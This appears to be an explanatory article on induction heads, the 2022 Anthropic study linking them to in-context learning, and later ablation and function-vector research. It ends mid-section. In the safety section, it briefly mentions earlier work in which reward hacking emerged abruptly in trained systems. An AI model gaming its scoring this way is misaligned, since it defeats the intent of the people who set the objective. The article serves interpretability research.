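# Induction heads and the in-context learning phase change: what the 2022 finding did for AI safety research

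## What an induction head is, and how to tell whether later work builds on it

An induction head is a small component of a language model that looks back through the text for an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever word came next that time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) first described induction heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, after analyzing very small models at the AI company Anthropic. The following March, much the same group published a larger study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). They reported that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, in the same short stretch in which models become much better at using the text they are given. They also suggested that this change might matter for safety, because other abilities, including dangerous ones, may arrive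 just as suddenly, and researchers could study how this one happens inside the model.

Some of the later safety research that cites this finding depends on it, and some only mentions it in passing. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how the circuit works.

### What a transformer predicts

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current chat assistants. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The network first gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one.

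Loss measures how bad a prediction was. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that define it, to lower the average loss over billions of tokens.

The model's layers sit between its input and output. Each position in the text has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds to its values. Layers usually contain attention heads and blocks called MLPs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention heads as mostly moving information between positions, and MLPs as transforming what is already at a position.

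An attention head computes three vectors at each position. The query encodes what this position is looking for, the key encodes what the position has to offer a search, and the value is the content that the head will move if the search succeeds. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, set out the standard arithmetic. In its usual softmax form, the head's output at position i is

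cᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, and d is the dimension of a key. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights, and the head uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. In a language model, j runs only over the current and earlier positions, since the model has to predict the later tokens.

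A model's weights stay fixed while somebody uses it, but it does better with more text to go on. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they use the term in two senses. The first is few-shot learning, where a user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the model does the next one correctly. The second applies to prediction in general, where the model's loss is lower late in a text than early in it.

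Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" in the general sense. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token of a context minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative when later tokens are easier to predict, though they mostly report its magnitude. They acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary and that the score does not isolate any particular behaviour. A model that improves equally at every position keeps the same score. A model could also improve its score without getting better at any given few-shot task, which is why later work on function vector heads (heads whose output encodes which task the examples show) could reopen the question of what induction heads do.

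### The circuit, step by step

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and left out the MLP blocks, so that the models were simple enough to interpret. They acknowledge that this is a drastic simplification, since MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In the two-layer model they analysed most closely, one head in the first layer passed its output to several heads in the second layer, and these were the induction heads.

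In the invented text *Mrs Olwen Thrup smiled . Then Mrs Olwen*, there would be eight tokens if each word and the full stop were one token. The model has to predict what follows the second *Olwen*. A person would guess *Thrup*, having seen the name once.

The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and writes information about that token into the residual stream. The stream at *Thrup* then encodes both *Thrup* and the fact that *Olwen* came before it.

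The induction head, in the later layer, builds its keys from those marks and its query from the current token, *Olwen*. The query therefore matches the key at position 3, which is marked "after *Olwen*". The head copies the token at that position, *Thrup*, and raises its logit. Elhage and colleagues describe the keys as shifted because the head computes each one from the token one step back, so a search for the current token finds the token that followed its earlier occurrence. They call the arrangement K-composition, since the earlier head changes the later head's keys.

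With invented scores of 5 for the match and 0 for everything else, the eight positions look like this:

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | 0 | 0.006 |
| 2 | Olwen | after Mrs | 0 | 0.006 |
| 3 | Thrup | after Olwen | 5 | 0.955 |
| 4 | smiled | after Thrup | 0 | 0.006 |
| 5 | . | after smiled | 0 | 0.006 |
| 6 | Then | after . | 0 | 0.006 |
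| 7 | Mrs | after Then | 0 | 0.006 |
| 8 | Olwen | after Mrs | 0 | 0.006 |

The attention figures follow from softmax: e⁵ is about 148, and 148 / (148 + 7) is about 0.95. Suppose also that the rest of the network gave *Thrup* a probability of 1%, and that the induction head adds 3 to its logit. Adding 3 to a logit multiplies the odds by e³, roughly 20, so the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 20 to 99, and the probability rises to about 17%. If *Thrup* does come next, the loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 1.8. If another token comes next, its probability is about a sixth lower because of the boost, and the loss is 0.17 higher. With these numbers, the boost lowers the average loss whenever the guess is right more than about one time in seventeen, which is easy to achieve in ordinary text because names and phrases often recur.

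Attention weights always add up to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when the current token is new. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads then attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing. They also found that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends a little further back than one token, presumably so that an induction head can match on a longer stretch of text. Models that store position information in the residual stream can also use a different algorithm that works on positions.

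Olsson and colleagues explain the name by analogy with inductive reasoning, because the head predicts that if B followed A earlier, B will follow A again. The rule works for any A and B, so the head doesn't need a memorised table of which words go together. Nelson Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that it "looks a little more like abstract reasoning, or implementing an algorithm".

### Why one layer is not enough

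Without the previous-token head, the search fails. A head in the first layer scores a position using only the current token and the token at that position. In the example, it would have to score *Thrup* highly because *Olwen* comes before it, but the *Thrup* position doesn't yet contain any information about that *Olwen*. The head could easily find the first *Olwen*, but copying from there would only predict *Olwen* again.

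According to Elhage and colleagues, one-layer models learn a large table of skip-trigrams, which are patterns of the form "if A appeared somewhere earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Much of the table is used for crude copying, and 10 of the 12 heads in one of their models did mostly that. This copying can resemble induction. A name such as *Ralph* is often one token after a space but two tokens, *R* and *alph*, without one. Some heads attend from *R* back to an earlier *Ralph* and predict *alph*. This works because the model learned in training which pieces belong together, and it has not learned this for *Olwen Thrup*.

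The table also has odd faults, because one part of a head determines where it attends and a separate part determines what it outputs. A head that raises the logit of *mind* after "keep … in" and of *bay* after "keep … at" must therefore also raise the logit of *bay* after "keep … in".

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved the limit in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They measure a transformer's size as the number of heads times the vector width times the bits of precision, and prove that a one-layer model needs a size that grows in proportion to the length of the text to solve the task. A two-layer model can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant width, and precision that grows only as the logarithm of the length, provided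 there are no more distinct tokens than positions.

The proof splits the text between two people. Alice knows a list of bits, and Bob knows which of them the model has to retrieve. The text interleaves her bits with his markers. A single layer scores each token without regard to its neighbour, so Alice's tokens affect the last position only through a few sums. If the model were small, she could send Bob those sums in a message shorter than her list, and he could finish the calculation to recover any bit he wanted. No message shorter than the list can make every bit recoverable, so the model cannot be small. The theorem does not rule out a one-layer model that is big enough. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the positive half of the result by proving that two layers suffice even when the head must match on several preceding tokens.

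A change to the architecture supports the same conclusion. Olsson and colleagues modified one-layer models to blend each token's key with the previous token's key, which is what a previous-token head supplies. In-context learning then developed in these models, though it had not in unmodified one-layer models.

### Recognising a head and removing it

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described an induction head as a cluster of mechanisms they could read off the weights. They checked whether each candidate head's attention matched a token with earlier copies of itself and whether its output copied the token it attended to. All the induction heads scored at the extreme on both. The researchers also ran the heads on random tokens repeated three times. Random text is the hardest test because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

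Reading weights becomes much harder in large models with MLP blocks, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. An induction head is any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Heads meet these two conditions to varying degrees, and the label applies to those at the upper end of the range. The definition doesn't specify the mechanism, so one paper may use "induction head" to mean a mechanism and another to mean a score on a test.

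Researchers test what a head does by ablating it, which means removing it and running the model without it. Olsson and colleagues ran each ablation on 10,000 examples. The compute needed to ablate every head in turn grows faster than the size of the model. They estimated that it grows about twentyfold for a model ten times larger, and they did no ablations on their full-scale models. Ablation can also mislead, because removing a head may change little when another head does the same job.

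A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. By repeating a measurement on a series of checkpoints, researchers can see when a head began to matter. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) does this in a small model and finds that first-layer heads help directly with the task early in training but not towards the end.

### Direct use, motivation, illustration

The best way to sort later work is to ask what would change in it if the finding were false. A work uses the finding directly if its method would stop working or its results would come out differently. The finding served as motivation if it gave the researchers their question but their results would stand anyway. It is an illustration if the text would read the same with the mention deleted. These grades don't come from a published scale, and some works fall between two of them.

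Whether later work builds on "the finding" depends on which of three claims is meant. By 2021, Elhage and colleagues had claimed that induction heads exist and copy by matching. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues claimed that the heads form abruptly, together with a jump in in-context learning. They also put forward a bolder hypothesis, that induction heads are the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models, but called their evidence for it preliminary and indirect. A tool for finding circuits might rely on only the first claim.

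Sanford and colleagues use the finding as motivation. They took their task from the Anthropic papers, but their theorem concerns an exactly defined task and would hold even if no real model contained an induction head. Barez and colleagues use the finding as an illustration when they define a circuit as a set of components and connections that together contribute to a behaviour. They give the induction head as an example, but the definition doesn't depend on it. Their survey also returns to induction heads as a case study in several later chapters, where more may depend on them, so the grade applies to a particular use of the finding, and one long work can receive more than one.

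A citation alone does not show that a later paper builds on the work it cites. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) used a network of 185,384 papers to study how interpretability and analysis research, which examines the inner workings of language models, influences the rest of natural language processing. The most influential interpretability and analysis papers are cited mostly as background. Papers outside the field cite this research frequently, but 28 of the 50 most-cited outside papers were not "highly influenced" by any of it, according to labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar. But among less prominent outside papers that did draw heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability and analysis works, over a third proposed new methods.

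Mosbach and colleagues built their network starting from two conferences, ACL and EMNLP, and warn that it may miss influential work published as blog posts, including Anthropic's. Both induction-head papers first appeared on an Anthropic website, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

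## The 2022 Anthropic study: what it measured and what it claimed

Because reading weights did not extend to models with dozens of layers, Olsson and colleagues studied what induction heads do there less directly. They compare their approach to neuroscience, where a researcher may learn what a part of the brain does by watching it develop, studying patients with injuries to it, or interfering with it in animals. Their equivalents were saving models at many points in training, altering the architecture, and removing heads. They call the resulting case "circumstantial" but published it partly to encourage researchers to report such evidence before it is conclusive.

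### The models and the measurements

The study covers 34 transformers. The researchers trained a set of small models with one to six layers, half of them with MLP blocks and half without, on about 10 billion tokens of web text, books and code. They trained a second set of small models on books alone. They also used six full-scale models that Anthropic had for other projects, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The remaining models either have a modified architecture or serve as unmodified controls. The 34 models are not fully independent, because each was trained only once and all the models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order.

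The small models have 200 checkpoints each, about one every 50 million tokens. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 each, and the number of training steps doubles from nearly every checkpoint to the next. All the full-scale models have a checkpoint at about 2.15 billion tokens, and the four smaller ones have their next two at about 4.3 billion and 8.6 billion. A change that happens between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens therefore has only one checkpoint inside it, so an abrupt change and a fairly gradual one could look much alike.

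At each checkpoint, the researchers ran the model on the same 10,000 passages of 512 tokens and recorded its losses. The in-context learning score compares the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th, in nats, the unit for losses that use the natural logarithm. A score with a magnitude of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) the probability it gives the correct 50th token. The researchers also picked one token at random from each passage and tracked the loss on these tokens through training. The resulting 10,000 numbers at each checkpoint serve as a fingerprint of the model's behavior, which they could compare across models.

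The researchers scored every attention head on two tests. For prefix matching, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured how much of the head's attention went from each token to the ones that had followed it in earlier repeats. For copying, they fed the model 25 random tokens and checked which logits the head's output directly raised. The score, on a scale from −1 to 1, was higher when more of the total increase went to the token the head was attending to. Each score is an average over only ten random sequences. The researchers also mistakenly left the start-of-text token out of the copying test, which gave some heads misleadingly low scores. Both scores still correlated well with measures taken from the weights in the small attention-only models, but the researchers could not make that check in the large models.

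The researchers ran more than 50,000 ablations, all on small models. For the main results, they ran the model once and recorded where every head attended, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the other heads forced to attend where they had before. This isolates what the head's output adds to the prediction, but it hides any effect the head has on where later heads attend. If they removed the previous-token head this way, the induction head would still attend to the right position, because the recorded attention already reflects the previous-token head's output. The method therefore attributes to the induction head what the two heads do together.

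### Six arguments and how the researchers graded them

Olsson and colleagues distinguished the claim that induction heads account for some in-context learning from the stronger claim that they account for most of it. For three classes of model, they graded how strongly each of six arguments supports each claim. In the table, the grade before the slash is for "some" and the grade after it is for "most". A dash means they gave no grade.

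| Argument | Kind of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The changes happen together | correlational | medium / medium | medium / medium | medium / medium |
| 2. Changing the architecture moves both | interventional | medium / medium | medium / medium | weak / weak |
| 3. Removing the heads removes the learning | causal | strong / strong | strong / medium | – / – |
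| 4. The same heads do more abstract things | plausibility | – / – | – / – | plausible / plausible |
| 5. The mechanism should have this effect | mechanistic | strong / weak | strong / – | medium / – |
| 6. Large models look like small ones | analogy | – / – | – / – | by analogy / by analogy |
| Overall | strongest of the above | strong / strong | strong / medium | medium / medium |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium." That rating comes entirely from Argument 1, which is correlational. The paper's other evidence for the claim in large models is weak, an argument from plausibility, or an analogy. Later writers who cite the study for the idea that induction heads drive in-context learning in general are relying on that one rating.

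### Argument 1: the changes happen together

In models with more than one layer, the magnitude of the in-context learning score jumps early in training from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, then stays near that level for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues place the jump between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. Over 75% of the final score forms in that window.

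The researchers scored the heads on prefix matching and found that induction heads form in the same window. The loss curve also has a small bump there. Loss normally falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, but in this window it briefly falls faster again, and the researchers found no other place in training where that happens. They point out that the loss is an average over so many tokens that a model could learn arithmetic without visibly changing the curve, so a visible bump implies a widespread change in behaviour. When they reduced the fingerprints to the two dimensions along which the models vary most, each model's path through training also turned sharply in the window.

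One-layer models never form induction heads, their in-context learning score never rises much, and their loss curve has no bump. In the small models, the loss of deeper networks first diverges from that of the one-layer network at the bump.

The researchers compared the model's loss on each token of the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. Most of the differences involved repetition. The model got much better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", a name that recurs throughout the paragraph. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head should produce this mixture of gains and losses, but the researchers present the single paragraph only as an illustration.

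The boundaries of the window are less firm than the headline figures suggest. Olsson and colleagues give a range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the main text, but their notes on training place the small models' phase change at about 1 to 3 billion, and they do not reconcile the two. Models trained differently are also unlikely to match these figures. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the heads form at different points when the batch size (how many texts the model processes per weight update) or the context size changes, even when training is measured in tokens.

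The researchers also considered whether the training schedule had caused the change, and concluded that nothing known had. According to their notes, they reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights, at about 5 billion tokens, after the small models' phase change. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and that overlaps with the earlier range. This seems unlikely to explain the jump, since one-layer models had the same schedule and no jump.

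"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also raises a more serious worry, that of a shared cause. The phase change may be when a model first learns to make heads in different layers work together. Induction heads would form then, but so might other mechanisms that need several layers, and any of these could contribute to in-context learning. The timing can't distinguish this explanation from one in which induction heads are responsible. The paper adds that the case for induction heads is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training, since the mechanisms behind a constant in-context learning score could change a good deal in between.

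### Argument 2: the smeared key

Observing that two things move together is weaker than moving one of them and watching the other. Olsson and colleagues did this by making induction heads easier to form. Their tool was the blending of neighbouring keys mentioned earlier, which they call the "smeared key" architecture:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, k′ⱼ is the key the head actually uses, α is a number each head learns in training, and σ is a function that maps α into the range from 0 to 1. If σ(α) is 0.1, the key at *Thrup* in the earlier example is one tenth *Thrup* and nine tenths *Olwen*. A query for *Olwen* then matches at *Thrup*, and a single layer can complete the name. The first token keeps its ordinary key because nothing comes before it.

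The researchers worked out in advance what to expect under each hypothesis. If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads are one of several major mechanisms, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models developed in-context learning and two-layer models developed it sooner than their controls, which matched the first prediction.

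The smeared-key experiment is probably the study's most informative test of the link between induction heads and the jump in in-context learning. As Barez and colleagues point out, ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, while the smeared key changes how the circuit forms. Olsson and colleagues write that the change comes earlier in models with two or more layers, and Barez and colleagues say the same of deeper models, but the study presents smeared-key models with only one and two layers. The modification also gives a head access to the previous token for any purpose, and a one-layer model might find uses for that besides induction.

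Neel Nanda, a lead contributor to the study, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the change makes strict induction possible in one layer but doesn't help heads that match on several preceding tokens or heads that work by shifting positions. He thought the study's other results would hold whichever of these mechanisms a head used.

The researchers rated the argument "weak" for large models. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large rise in in-context learning, which allows for additional mechanisms in larger models. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the mechanism changes later in training.

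### Argument 3: removing the heads

Olsson and colleagues regard the ablations as by far their strongest evidence, for the models they cover. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appears to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. They also measured how a model's per-token losses changed during the phase change, and compared this with the effect of removing each head. Removing an induction head moved the losses back towards their values before the phase change.

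Ablation suits attention-only models because their output is close to a sum of contributions from each head, plus a term that depends only on the current token. Removing one head is a fair way to measure its share. In models with MLP blocks, the heads' outputs are processed further, so the total is no longer a simple sum, and ablating a head might disrupt an MLP block unrelated to that head's function. The researchers therefore treat the results as conclusive for small attention-only models but only suggestive for small models with MLPs.

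Oddly, ablating most of the heads that were not induction heads raised the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context can help with more tokens, and the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens widens. A model's score can therefore improve because the model has become worse. This doesn't undo the main result, that ablating induction heads lowered the score, but it is a reason not to read the score as a plain measure of ability.

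The researchers list two exceptions as unexplained. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head developed late in training, yet removing it had an effect similar to undoing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one particular induction head moved the score in the opposite direction from the one expected.

### Argument 4: heads that do more than copy

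Literal copying could hardly explain most of what people find useful about in-context learning, such as few-shot learning. To explain that too, induction heads would have to do something more general. Olsson and colleagues suggest a looser version of the rule, in which a head finds an earlier token similar to the current one and predicts something similar to what followed that earlier token.

They looked for such heads in their 13-billion-parameter model and describe three, all of which met the definition of an induction head on random text:

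| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The copying head repeats names and whole sentences. The translation head works on a sentence given in English, French and German. As the model produces one version, the head attends to the word in the earlier versions whose meaning should come next, so its attention jumps around where the word order differs. Its copying score is low, and it does not always raise the logit of the right word directly. The researchers guess that later layers do the remaining processing.

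The researchers tested the third head on a small made-up task. Each line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number from 0 to 3 that labels the combination, such as 0 for a month with an animal and 3 for a colour with a fruit. The model has to work out the labels from the earlier lines. When the model is about to predict a label, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, compared with about a quarter if it spread its attention evenly. It often skips lines that share a word with the current line but belong to another category.

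This result is the closest the study comes to few-shot learning, and the same head also copies random tokens. The researchers offer two explanations. Copying may be a special case of a more general matching algorithm, much as translating English into English is a special case of translation. Or the head may copy when it reads raw tokens and do something more abstract when it reads the output of earlier layers. But the evidence comes from three heads out of 1,600 in that model, and the researchers did not ablate any of them to test whether the model's performance on these tasks depended on them. They graded the argument only as "plausibility". Others have since run ablations on few-shot tasks, including Crosbie and Shutova (2024) in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) presents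 function vector heads as a distinct mechanism, which complicates the 2022 study's claim that induction heads may account for most in-context learning.

### Arguments 5 and 6: from the mechanism, and from small models to large

Argument 5 is based on how induction heads work. An induction head treats the earlier text as a set of examples, finds the nearest match and copies what came next. This works better with more examples, so a model with induction heads should predict late tokens better than early ones, which is how the study defines in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues think this makes it very likely that the heads contribute to in-context learning in models of every size, but the argument doesn't show how much.

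"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" makes a stronger argument for the two-layer attention-only model, where the researchers could read the circuit off the weights. The only other candidate explanation for the jump in in-context learning was plain copying heads, which one-layer models also have without showing the jump. Even so, the researchers graded the argument "weak" for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning in this class of model. They gave no grade for larger models, where they could not take the circuit apart. They also found signs that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has induction heads that use a position-based algorithm. In this algorithm, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

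Argument 6 extrapolates from small models to large ones. The full-scale models also go through the phase change, end up with about the same score, follow similar paths in the fingerprint analysis, and form induction heads. The researchers ask why, if large models used a different mechanism for in-context learning, none of these measurements shows any sign of it. On AXRP, Nanda called Argument 6 "kind of cheating". He thought the inference was correct but didn't deserve its own number, since it amounts to the claim that the first five arguments, which are stronger for small models, obviously carry over.

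The study's central question is whether the small-model results carry over to larger models, and there is a specific reason to doubt that they do. Larger models have many more heads and can form combinations of them that small models can't. If all the heads that work in combination form during the same window, then above some size the ones that are not induction heads could together account for more of the improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues call this the most compelling alternative they see. Every measurement they made on the full-scale models is compatible with it, because those measurements track when things appear, and under this alternative they would also appear in the same window. Ablations on the full-scale models could have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

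In the small attention-only models, induction heads sit in the last layer, whereas in the 24- and 40-layer models most sit in the first half of the network. Unlike the small models, the full-scale models with more than 16 layers also have a few heads that match prefixes well but have a negative copying score. These heads find the token that followed the earlier match but do not promote it. The researchers did not know what these heads were for.

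### A score that stays the same

Surprisingly, the in-context learning score after the phase change is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters, and it changes little with further training. Olsson and colleagues checked whether this was due to their choice of the 50th and 500th tokens by comparing the last token of an 8,192-token context with various earlier ones. The large models' scores still varied only slightly.

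The researchers traced the reason to the start of the text. Large models predict every token better than small ones, but they gain most of that advantage in the first ten tokens. After that, models of all sizes reduce their loss by a roughly fixed amount. The researchers suggest that large models have more knowledge of the world and so need less from the context. They also argue that the same 0.4 nats is probably harder for a large model to achieve, because it starts from a lower loss and has already made the easy gains. They say they do not know why the extra ability and the extra difficulty cancel so closely.

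This matters more for the majority claim than "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" acknowledges. A score that is the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model cannot measure what the larger model can do with a prompt that the smaller one can't. Those extra abilities, including most few-shot learning, are a large part of why people care about in-context learning. Showing that induction heads produce the 0.4 nats would not explain them.

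In the training curves, the loss of large models falls faster than that of small models before the phase change and more slowly after it. Olsson and colleagues take this reversal as another sign that the phase change is a turning point in training, though they have no explanation for it.

### What the study claimed about safety

The study was done for the sake of safety. The researchers hope that understanding a network's internal workings will help people trust it or catch its problems, and they describe their work as a very preliminary step. Their specific claims are more modest than later citations sometimes suggest.

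The claim that later work has taken up most is about sudden change. Olsson and colleagues write that researchers and society will find it harder to prepare if a network's behaviour jumps from one scale to the next. Abilities such as adding long numbers sometimes appear abruptly as models train or grow, and an unwanted behaviour could do the same. They cite earlier work in which reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in how its designers score it, emerged abruptly. They suggest that a close study of one phase change might hold general lessons for safety problems in future systems, though the study itself does not draw any.

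The change Olsson and colleagues studied differs from the one they worry about. Induction heads form during training, at a similar point in models whose sizes differ a thousandfold, so a developer who knows about them can expect them in the next model too. The worry is about an ability that is absent at one scale and present at the next. Apart from the step from one layer to two, the study contains no example of this. Olsson and colleagues recognize the distinction and say that their case most resembles grokking, in which a network partway through training jumps from guessing to perfect answers on new examples.

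On the AXRP podcast, Nanda offered a "toy hypothesis" that most circuits form through a phase change, as induction heads do, and that induction heads were just big enough for somebody to notice. He added that few people had checked. If he is right, most of these changes would be too small to show up in the loss, and researchers would have to know what to look for inside the network.

The study's second concern is in-context learning itself. Even after training ends, a model that learns from its context can behave differently after a long prompt than after a short one, and its developers may not foresee how. Some researchers think that the examples in a prompt only help a model locate something it has already learned. Olsson and colleagues reply that the behaviour it locates could still be surprising and unwanted. This concern would apply even if induction heads had nothing to do with in-context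 learning.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also addresses mesa-optimisation, the hypothesis that a trained model might develop its own optimisation process, which runs inside it while people use it. Some safety researchers had suspected that in-context learning was a case of this. The study concludes that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning "at least in small models", and reports no evidence of mesa-optimisers. An induction head is a search-and-copy routine, so this finding answers the question for a two-layer model without MLPs. For large models, the study found no optimiser, but its tests looked for copying and prefix matching and would probably have missed one.

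The paper also makes two claims about the science that safety work might draw on. The first is about scaling laws and circuit research. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as its size, data and computing power grow, without describing what happens inside the model. Circuit research studies the inside but usually explains little about overall loss. Olsson and colleagues compare the two to thermodynamics and the physics of single particles. They think the phase change could connect them, because it shows up in the loss curve and a circuit explains it. The second claim is about an earlier finding that one-layer transformers do not follow the same scaling laws as deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues call it plausible that this is because one-layer models lack induction heads, but they did not test the idea.

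Finally, Olsson and colleagues claimed that, as far as they knew, they were the first to give a mechanistic account of a phase change in machine learning. The description is fair for small attention-only models, because they could name the circuit, read it off the weights, make it form earlier and remove it. They explain which circuit appears and what the model can do afterwards, but not why the circuit appears suddenly or why it appears at that point in training.

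## Later tests of the link between induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues removed heads only from small models, so their evidence for large ones was mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appear at about the same time in training. This left open whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in larger models, and whether models gain that ability during the phase change. Later researchers have studied the first question by removing heads from larger trained models, and the second by changing how models are trained.

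### Removing the heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova ran the missing ablations on two open models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked every head by prefix matching on 50 random tokens repeated four times, and left out the copying test. They acknowledge that this is a proxy, since confirming an induction head would require checking its mechanism. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and a few scored as high as 0.98.

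They then removed the top 1% of heads (about 10 in Llama-3-8B) or the top 3% (about 31). To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output over 500 long passages of ordinary text, because setting the output to zero can put later layers in a state that never occurred in training. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

The tests needed tasks the model could not answer from memory. In some, the prompt labelled strings of letters "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as *X H X H*, and "Bar" if they did not, and the model had to label a new string. In others, the label depended on the categories of two words, for example a fruit followed by an animal. If the query was *mango shark*, the prompt never included an example such as *mango monkey*, so matching the exact word would not help. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy in percent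 after ten examples, where guessing would score 50.

| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Top 3% kept, matching blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, first set | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
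| Word pairs, second set | 99.4 | 94.9 | 67.2 | 81.1 | 97.7 |

The "up to about 32%" in their abstract refers to the first row, where performance fell 31.6 percentage points with 1% of the heads removed. Removing a random 1% lowered it by 5.4 points. Performance on the word pairs barely changed with 1% removed but fell about 30 points with 3% removed.

The "matching blocked" column shows the results of attention knockout, a more targeted intervention. Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier. On the letter patterns, this caused most of the performance loss that removing the heads did, which is good evidence that the matching itself matters there. On the word pairs, it caused only a little over half of the loss. Either the blocking missed some matches, or the heads were also doing something else.

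On standard language tasks, removing the heads brought few-shot performance close to the model's performance with no examples. This is stronger evidence than the 2022 study had for large models, because it is causal and measures task accuracy instead of a difference in loss. Its weakness is the method used to choose the heads, since a head can score highly on prefix matching but be useful because of another mechanism.

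### Heads that carry the task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), Eric Todd and colleagues described attention heads whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt show. Roee Hendel and colleagues found much the same thing at about the same time. If a prompt reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer, *Cairo*, is nowhere in the text, so a head that copies can't supply it. But if a head passes on something like "give the capital", later layers can look the answer up.

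Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt set out the method for finding these heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. For one head and one task, it has three steps:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for the task and average the head's output. Call the average ā.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Greece might go with Beijing. The prompt no longer shows the task.
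3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, once as it is and once with the head's output replaced by ā. The head's function vector score is the rise in the probability of the right answer:

score = p(right answer | shuffled prompt, head's output set to ā) − p(right answer | shuffled prompt)

A high score means that the head's output alone restores some of what the shuffling destroyed. The function vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' average outputs. When Yin and Steinhardt added this vector to the residual stream a third of the way through the network, most of the models they tested, though not Pythia 2.8B, recovered most of their accuracy on shuffled prompts.

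### Separating two kinds of head that overlap

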